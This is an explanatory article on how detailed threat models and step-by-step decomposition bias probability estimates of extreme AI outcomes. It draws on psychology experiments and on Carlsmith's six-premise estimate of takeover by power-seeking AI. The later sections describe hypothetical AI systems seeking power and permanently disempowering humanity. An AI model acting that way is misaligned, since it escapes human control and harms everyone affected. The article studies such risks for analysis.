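# Do detailed threat models make analysts neglect extreme AI outcomes?

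## Threat models, forecasts and the tails of a distribution

A threat model describes the steps by which a source of danger could lead to a particular harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), a threat model might describe how a chatbot explains laboratory procedures to a small group, which then uses them to release a pathogen, causing a number of deaths. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the most common threat models among major AI developers are that their products could help someone build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls on its signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods.

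A detailed threat model focuses analysts on one path to one harm. The outcomes that matter most may be far from that path, either catastrophes such as mass death or permanent loss of human control, or futures that turn out far better than anyone's central estimate. Some researchers think that working in such detail leads analysts to give these extremes too little weight. Others suspect it leads them to give the extremes too much, because a vivid story is easy to believe.

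### Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk

The standard definition of risk in engineering comes from two analysts who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and the damage $x_i$ it would do. The risk is the whole list:

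$$R=\{(s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i)\},\quad i=1,2,\dots,N$$

A threat model answers the question "what can happen?" in detail, but it need not answer the other two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes mechanisms of catastrophe in detail but cautions that research on failure modes does not by itself establish a probability of extinction. Usage of the term also varies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves "threat modeling" mostly for cases with an adversary who intends harm, while Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, applies "threat model" to pathways to existential catastrophe. In its broad sense, the term covers attackers, accidents and AI systems that pursue their own goals, whatever the size of the harm.

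Kaplan and Garrick then ordered the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities, starting from the worst. This gives the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage, which risk analysts call an exceedance probability. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the curve of these probabilities across all levels of damage. They rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they thought a single number was "not a big enough concept" to describe risk. They thought one curve was not enough either, because analysts are usually unsure how often each scenario would occur. A full statement of the risk therefore takes a family of curves, each marked with the analyst's confidence that the true frequency is no higher.

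They also considered an objection that applies directly to threat models. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, complained that no analyst can list the infinitely many possible scenarios, so the danger lies in the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a row, $s_{N+1}$, for all other scenarios, which makes the list logically complete. This residual category still needs a probability, and an analyst who leaves out the row has in effect given it a probability of zero.

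### Three ways of judging AI risk

Detailed scenario work assesses a risk by breaking it into parts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues split the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a best guess and a range for each part, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. Estimating a whole from its parts in this way is called decomposition. Other scenario work gives no numerical estimates, and instead tells a story about the future or maps the causes of a harm so that a company knows where to put its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that pairs each catastrophic outcome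 in its safety framework with a threat scenario, then looks for the AI capabilities that would let someone carry it out.

Respondents to an expert survey usually give a holistic estimate, which is a single judgement of the whole outcome, such as the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction. The main attraction of this method is that respondents can allow for routes to disaster that nobody has written down. Its weakness is that no one can inspect their reasoning. Convergence Analysis quotes Grace and colleagues, who ran a large survey of AI experts and warned that answers to many questions varied widely and that the phrasing of a question affected the results. Some surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts estimate, see or discuss one another's answers, and estimate again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 272 experts from around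 the world. Murray and colleagues also use a modified Delphi procedure, but for each part of a decomposed model. Surveys and scenario work therefore differ in what experts are asked to estimate, even if the experts are the same people.

Forecasting tournaments ask many participants precisely worded questions and reward accuracy, or sometimes persuasiveness. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, but an AI catastrophe has no obvious set of similar events. The results so far are modest. An analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance, although an earlier analysis of other AI questions was more favourable. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought AI specialists together with superforecasters, people whose predictions in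 earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed widely.

### Median, mean and tail

Suppose a technology causes a loss of $1 billion in 90 years out of 100, $10 billion in 9, and $1,000 billion in 1.

| Kind of year | Probability | Loss | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | $1 billion | 100% |
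| Bad | 9% | $10 billion | 10% |
| Worst | 1% | $1,000 billion | 1% |

The median is the middle value when all the years stand in order of loss. Here it is $1 billion. The mean is the total loss divided by the number of years:

$$0.90\times 1+0.09\times 10+0.01\times 1000=11.8$$

The mean annual cost over the 100 years is $11.8 billion, and the worst year accounts for $10 billion of that. Without that year, the mean falls to about $1.8 billion, while the median stays at $1 billion. An insurer who priced the technology from the median would charge less than a tenth of the expected cost.

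The tails of a distribution are the unlikely outcomes at either end. Where a tail begins is a matter of convention, and conventions in AI policy differ widely. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe. California's law on frontier AI, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Two analysts can therefore both report on "catastrophic risk" while referring to different parts of the distribution.

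### Omission, narrowing and summary loss

An analysis can miss a tail through omission, when some scenarios were never listed. In the example, omission would mean that nobody wrote down the worst year. Jackson and colleagues gathered 22 experts for a workshop on AI risk modelling, and the discussion suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, since any project has to pick a few scenarios from a vast number. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues chose 14 features of the future of AI with 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that best matched clusters in the answers. This is a sensible way to make the problem manageable, but it is likely to leave out a future that hardly any expert expects, because the answers will not form a cluster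 around it.

Company frameworks have a similar gap. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that focusing on what a model can do obscures the risk from how people configure it, give access to it and connect it to other systems. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, treat events that nobody has imagined as the central obstacle, because an analyst cannot assign a probability to an event that is not in the set of possibilities.

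Narrowing happens when the scenario is on the list but the range around the estimate is too small. If the analyst includes the worst year but puts its loss at $100 billion, the mean comes out at $2.8 billion, less than a quarter of the true figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method. Their experts give ranges for their uncertainty about the average value of a quantity, not for how widely individual cases vary around that average. The method therefore probably understates the total risk where distributions are fat-tailed, meaning that very large values stay fairly likely. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

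Assumptions about how a threat model's parameters are related can also narrow its range of outcomes. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their parameters as independent. But an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. For example, an attack might have five steps, and a new AI system might be equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of success at every step, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. The attack then succeeds about 30 percent of the time on average. An analyst who treats the steps as independent, each equally likely to have a 90 or a 10 percent chance of success, gets about 3 percent. Assuming independence lowers the probability that every step is easy from one in two to one in 32, and it lowers the probability that every step is hard by the same amount.

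In summary loss, the analysis includes the tail but the published figure does not show it. The median loss would be $1 billion whether the worst year cost $1,000 billion or a thousand times that. A 90 percent interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, runs from $1 billion to $10 billion and also leaves out the worst year. The mean does reflect the worst year, but a reader who sees only $11.8 billion cannot tell whether losses are similar every year or come mostly from a rare disaster. Summary loss is easy to fix because the analysts already have the numbers and need only publish more of the distribution, whereas omission and narrowing require new analysis.

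### Little harm and great benefit

The term "benign extreme" covers two quite different outcomes at the good end of the distribution. In one, the feared harm barely appears. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, and that most of the systems institutions use to make predictions about individuals still rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. If more capable systems also spread slowly, some of the harms in today's threat models could arrive late or stay small. A risk curve can represent this outcome as damage close to zero.

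At the other extreme, the benefits are very large, for instance through faster drug discovery. A scale of damage cannot record such benefits. The international standard ISO 31000 allows risk to include good effects as well as bad, but Touzet and colleagues note that many experts disagree, and they define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That definition is reasonable for safety engineering, but it excludes great benefits from an AI risk model, however careful the modeller. Kaplan and Garrick themselves held that no one can call a risk acceptable without weighing the costs and benefits that come with it.

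Convergence Analysis found the same imbalance in published work, with much less on "theories of victory", its term for ways humanity could avoid an existential catastrophe, than on threat models.

### The two claims about detail

One claim is that detailed threat models lead analysts to assign less probability to extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues concede that breaking a judgement into explicit pathways "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert judging the whole outcome might have counted. Detail can also give the resulting estimates what Jackson and colleagues call a false sense of accuracy, so that analysts stop asking what those estimates leave out.

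The rival claim is that vivid detail leads analysts to give extreme outcomes too much weight and uneventful futures too little. People tend to judge an event more probable when someone spells out its component cases, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. A catastrophe with named actors and dates is also easier to picture than a decade in which little goes wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues expect a well-run process to correct errors in both directions. They propose that one team write detailed narratives of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Writing the narratives would identify events no one had imagined, and pricing them would keep the implausible ones from getting too much weight. Carpenter and colleagues base this on a mathematical model of the process, which relies on assumptions about what the writing and pricing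 cost.

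## Experiments on how detail changes probability judgements

Psychologists began testing both claims in the 1970s. Their participants judged cars, patients and diplomatic crises, not AI, so these experiments cannot show how large any error in AI risk analysis is. But several experiments randomly assigned people to either a more detailed or a less detailed version of the same question, so the detail itself most likely caused any difference between the answers.

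### Removing branches from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees for hazards such as nuclear power, where there are too few accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier, in which college students studied a fault tree for a car that will not start. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, which had six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Another 29 students saw a tree with three of the named causes missing. Both groups learned from the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Each student then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

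| Cause | Full tree | Tree with three causes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

Students with the full tree attributed 39 failures in 100 to the three causes that the second group never saw. If the second group had allowed for those causes, it would have put about 46.8 failures under "all other problems", but it put only 14 there. It assigned most of the missing probability to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, giving each over 50% more than the full-tree group did. A third group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and the engine, and put 22.7 failures under "all other problems" when the full-tree answers implied 61.1.

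Because the estimates had to add up to 100, this experiment could show only how students divided the failures among causes. In a follow-up, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore make the listed causes look more important than they are and the total risk look smaller.

The same researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 16 mechanics who saw the shortened tree attributed 21.5 of every 100 failures to "all other problems", while the answers of the 13 who saw the full tree implied a figure of 44.1. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing probability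 to "all other problems" and the students only about a sixth, but the groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

Every group in these experiments had a residual category, so Kaplan and Garrick's extra row does not solve the problem if people put too small a number in it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for these low numbers. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results mainly supported the first explanation and, to a lesser extent, the second.

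Psychologists call this reliance on what comes easily to mind the availability heuristic, and it can also make people overestimate a risk. When Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes, the average estimate for botulism was 183, while the true figure was 2. The average estimate for stomach cancer was 3,283, while the true figure was 95,120. Participants generally knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated deaths from rare, dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from common, undramatic ones.

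### Adding detail to a story

The fault-tree experiments took detail away. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied what happens when someone adds it. By the rules of probability, two things cannot be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

$$P(A\ \text{and}\ B)\le P(B)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known test, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85 percent chose "bank teller and active feminist" over "bank teller".

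Another of their experiments is much closer to threat modelling. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one.

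The invasion raised the estimate because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested the role of causes with a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 percent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In a second version, the age and the heart attack were those of two unrelated men, so nothing connected the two facts, and the error rate fell to 29 percent.

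Adding an obvious cause to a scenario has less effect on estimates. Some of the Istanbul forecasters judged the chance of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and others judged the chance of that fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The average estimate was 0.22 percent for the fall alone and 0.36 percent for the two together, a smaller increase than in the diplomatic example. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that forecasters who read only about the fall in consumption had already thought of a price rise. If they were right, a threat model should raise estimates most when it describes a plausible route to harm that its readers had not considered.

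Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. For instance, a careful plan can fail in many ways, none of which makes a convincing story. An analyst of AI risk could therefore overestimate the probability of the catastrophe in the threat model and underestimate the combined probability of all the others.

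Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as Murray and colleagues do, guards against part of this problem, because each extra step can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. But someone still has to estimate each step's probability, and a persuasive story can inflate those estimates.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the conjunction fallacy is really an error in reasoning. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* reports that the effect is well documented but has no generally accepted explanation. Some critics think participants misread the question, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean believable. Participants also make the error much less often when they estimate a number of people instead of a probability.

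Misreading cannot explain all of these results. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included red, green, red, red, red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which could win only if the shorter one did too. Among the students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, even though they were asked only to choose a bet and not to judge probability. In Istanbul, each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have read "a suspension of relations" as "a suspension without an invasion".

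### Support theory and the unpacking effect

Tversky later worked with the psychologist Derek Koehler on a theory that covers both kinds of experiment. In *Support Theory* (1994) they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ as against an alternative $A$ is

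$$P(H,A)=\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)}$$

where $s$ is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The theory also assumes that a general description usually has less support than a list of the cases it contains. If $H$ consists of the cases $H_1$ and $H_2$, then

$$s(H)\le s(H_1)+s(H_2)$$

This second assumption produces the unpacking effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 for an analyst and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 4. The analyst then judges the probability of catastrophe to be 1/5, or 20 percent. If a colleague spells out three routes to catastrophe and support for catastrophe rises to 3, the probability becomes 3/7, or 43 percent. If the colleague instead spells out ways catastrophe might not happen, such as slow adoption or safeguards that work, and support for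 that side rises to 8, the probability falls to 1/9, or 11 percent. The theory predicts both changes even though the analyst has learned no new facts.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested these predictions on doctors. At Stanford, 59 hospital doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" on the short list covered the same illnesses as these three diagnoses and the long list's "none of the above" combined. Yet doctors gave it 50 percent on average, while those with the long list gave the corresponding entries a total of 69 percent. The average estimate for gastroenteritis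 was 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one.

Another experiment in the same study is especially relevant to extreme outcomes because it divided a continuous scale into parts. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
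| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen to the man, so the probabilities should total 100 percent. Each group overestimated the probability of its assigned outcome, including the groups assigned the best and worst outcomes. Physicians are unlikely to forget that a heart-attack patient might die, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention rather than memory. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which makes it less likely that they took the question as a hint that their assigned outcome was probable.

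The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half estimated the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, a total of 99. A single question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe might also avoid the excess, but a survey that asks experts about 24 AI risks separately might not.

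Lists can affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 percent of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32 percent did.

### Listed and unlisted outcomes

Support theory explains how detail can lower the judged probability of an extreme outcome in one analysis and raise it in another. People give an outcome more probability when it is listed separately than when it is left in a residual category. A threat model in which an attacker uses a chatbot to kill a few hundred people should therefore make that attack seem more likely. If the analyst is dividing a fixed total, it should also make both extinction and an uneventful decade seem less likely. A threat model of extinction should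 make extinction seem more likely, but it also leaves the uneventful decade off the list. Since threat models by definition describe harm, they probably lower the judged probability of the benign extreme more often than that of the catastrophic one.

Several later results support the main pattern. *Medicine in words and numbers* tested three more medical cases and found totals above 100 percent in all of them, whether people answered in words, in numbers or on a scale that combined the two. The excess was larger for longer lists. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* also reports that the excess grows with the number of separate events and, on average, disappears when there are only two and one of them must happen.

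*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a different explanation for this, in which neither vividness nor forgotten cases play any part. It treats a judgement as the result of imagining a small number of cases, $N$, and then pulling the answer towards 50 percent because so few cases are weak evidence. If $p$ is the share of imagined cases in which the event happens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull, the average estimate is

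$$\hat p=\frac{Np+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}$$

The pull raises every probability below 50 percent. When someone judges $M$ outcomes separately and exactly one of them must happen, the estimates add up to more than 1 by

$$\frac{(M-2)\,\alpha}{N+2\alpha}$$

With $N=10$ and $\alpha=1$, the probability estimates add up to 100 percent for two outcomes, about 117 percent for four and about 167 percent for ten. An event that never happens in the imagined cases still gets about 8 percent. If this account is right, asking about many unlikely catastrophes one at a time would inflate their combined probability even if none of the descriptions was vivid.

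The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, saw the same excess in the scenario exercises described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, broken down into more and more specific possibilities. As they imagined more futures, their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. Experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, were more prone to this than the rest. Foxes are the better forecasters elsewhere in the book, but open-mindedness seems to give little protection against this error and may make it worse.

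### When more detail lowers the estimate

Other experiments show that describing an event in more detail can lower its judged probability. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which this often happened, especially when people could already think of the details easily. Their explanation is that a longer description is harder to process, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. This fits the smaller effect that Tversky and Kahneman found for oil prices. Extra detail seems to raise an estimate mainly when it includes something people had not thought of, and a long account of a familiar danger could make that danger seem less likely.

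The choice of examples also affects estimates. Replacing "death from disease" with "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" can lower people's estimates, although the two phrases mean the same thing. Other diseases explain a death more readily than the three named. Likewise, a few far-fetched examples in a threat model might make a whole category of harm seem less plausible.

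People's probability estimates for two opposite possibilities add up to 100 percent less reliably than the Toronto result suggests. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, found totals both above and below 100 percent, and proposed an extension of support theory to account for them.

### Scenarios and the width of ranges

Most of these experiments asked for a single probability, but an analyst who estimates the size of a harm usually gives a range, and people's ranges tend to be too narrow even without a scenario. Slovic and colleagues summarise experiments in which people gave lower and upper limits that they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing the true value. The true value fell outside those limits 20 to 50 percent of the time, instead of the expected 2 percent. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted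 how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study prompted Kaplan and Garrick's residual category. The study set its limits by the same procedure that had produced this overconfidence in experiments. In 1978, a review committee was "certain" that the study's error bands were too small, but could not say by how much.

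In 1993, Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, examined whether scenarios could correct such overconfidence and found that they could widen people's ranges in some conditions and narrow them in others. In his view, scenario planning uses one bias to offset another. A detailed story makes an unusual future easier to believe, as in the conjunction fallacy, and this counters the overconfidence that keeps ranges narrow. On that reasoning, scenarios should help most when they lie far from the expected future in both directions. Scenarios that all stay close to it give people no reason to widen their ranges and may make them more confident in the ranges they already have.

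## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario protects against the conjunction fallacy, but it may also make a real danger look less likely than it is. Much of the argument about this in AI concerns one estimate, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Carlsmith split the risk of an AI takeover into six premises and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 percent by 2070. Other researchers soon used his premises as a reference point, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to them.

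### The six premises

Carlsmith worries that an AI system with its own goals would have a reason to gain power over people, since power helps with almost any goal. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would get them. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true.

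| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
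| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a reason for each figure. He put premise 2 no higher than 80 percent because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without any of them planning overall. He thought smaller accidents would probably give some warning before premise 4 came true. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the loss of all human power.

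Multiplying the probabilities step by step gives a 14 percent chance of at least $1 trillion in damage and a 5 percent chance of permanently losing control. These are two points on an exceedance curve, so they provide more information than the final figure alone. The estimate does not break down benign outcomes in the same way. The remaining 95 percent includes both a trillion-dollar disaster that people contain and a future in which AI cures most diseases.

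Quoting only Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate leaves out how uncertain he was about it. He called his numbers "unstable". In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave answers from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and that his central estimate varied from 1 to 10 percent depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. One possible reason appears in Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which prints Carlsmith's replies beside the criticisms. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so few disasters would stop between those two levels of harm.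 Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he was thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect this. If he changed only premise 5, he would have had to raise it from 40 to about 78 percent for the total to reach 10 percent, so he may well have changed other premises too.

Open Philanthropy also asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report, and most of them gave their own probabilities. Their estimates of the total risk differed widely, even though they agreed on the list of steps. Soares's total was above 77 percent, Daniel Kokotajlo's was 65 percent and Ben Garfinkel's was 0.4 percent. David Thorstad put premise 3 at 0.1 percent and premise 5 at 0.5 percent, and his total came to 0.00002 percent, or about one in five million.

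### Six steps with a shared cause

The main mathematical objection to multiplying steps is that, as in the earlier example of a five-step attack, one unknown fact may affect all of them. Suppose an analyst gives each of six steps a 60 percent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all six happen is

$$0.6^6\approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 percent. Now suppose that everything depends on how hard advanced AI is to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30 percent chance. The analyst thinks the two cases equally likely, so each step still has a 60 percent chance on average. But the chance of all six is now

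$$\tfrac12(0.9^6)+\tfrac12(0.3^6)\approx\tfrac12(0.531)+\tfrac12(0.0007)\approx 0.27$$

or 27 percent, nearly six times as high. There is also much more good news than the 4.7 percent suggests, because in half of the cases the risk is below 0.1 percent. Multiplying the averages hides a world in which catastrophe is more likely than not and another in which it is very improbable.

Carlsmith's method can handle this in principle, because he asked for the probability of each premise given the ones before it. In the example, those probabilities should be 60, 75, 84, 88, 89 and 90 percent, which multiply to 27 percent. They rise because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, and after three steps the analyst should be about 96 percent sure that it is.

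It is hard to tell whether Carlsmith raised his later probabilities enough to account for the earlier premises being true. The probabilities do not rise steadily, but they need not, because some premises are harder to meet than others. He wrote that the chance of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 are true. He also warned that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are because they struggle to imagine how much they would learn from the earlier ones coming true.

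In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of another AI risk model, based on the layers of protection that might prevent a catastrophe. Grossi argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any particular probabilities, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, had described the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* several years before Carlsmith's report. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a 50 percent chance. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at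 74 percent.

Yudkowsky thought people who reason this way usually make three mistakes. When they estimate the probability of a later stage, they fail to imagine how much they would have changed their minds if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, which may not require every listed stage. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages, which he thought a motivated sceptic would be tempted to do.

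Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate came mostly from its format. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ steps will give each about 50 percent, so the overall probability will drift towards $1/2^n$. This is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on a chain of conditions, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. Someone could just as easily make survival depend on a chain of conditions. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which Soares offered only as an illustration, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Catastrophe is then the likely outcome, even though each condition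 for survival is at least as likely as not to hold.

Eli Lifland, another reviewer, made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He suggests that Carlsmith's framing biases risk estimates downwards because it asks how humanity might avoid catastrophe. Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On this view, thinking carefully about the good outcome would raise the estimated risk, because that outcome also has demanding conditions.

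### Carlsmith's replies and the opposite worry

Carlsmith agreed that dividing an argument can distort it, but he thought that refusing to divide it can hide how many things have to go wrong. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Anyone judging that prediction should consider each part separately. He thought the skill lay in choosing premises that match the argument's real structure, and that a common cause linking several premises should itself be a premise.

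He thought the case for AI catastrophe needs about three separate claims: advanced AI arrives, controlling it is a serious problem, and people fail to solve that problem. Factors such as a very rapid rise in AI capabilities or general incompetence in how societies respond could make several of his premises true together. But he saw little connection between how hard the technical problem is and when advanced AI will arrive.

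If he is right, the 27 percent in the example is too high for his case. The total falls to about 8 percent if only three of the six steps share a cause and the other three are independent, each with a 60 percent chance. This is still well above 4.7 percent, but the correction is much smaller.

Carlsmith similarly doubted that all three conditions in Soares's chain for survival were necessary, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

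Other readers thought the chain might be too persuasive. In the discussion of the draft report, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5 percent estimate means being 95 percent sure that no such disaster will happen, which seemed to him far too confident. Another commenter replied that most events as specific as an AI system outmanoeuvring humanity do not happen, and that people consider this one only because of a special argument, which the commenter called "brittle and conjunctive". A participant with forecasting experience added that good forecasters often use steps to correct a tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

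Carlsmith partly shared this doubt. His picture of the future felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expected such pictures to be wrong in general. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. People easily accept each step of a coherent story that their friends believe, so they may give every step too high a probability, and multiplying the probabilities does not correct this.

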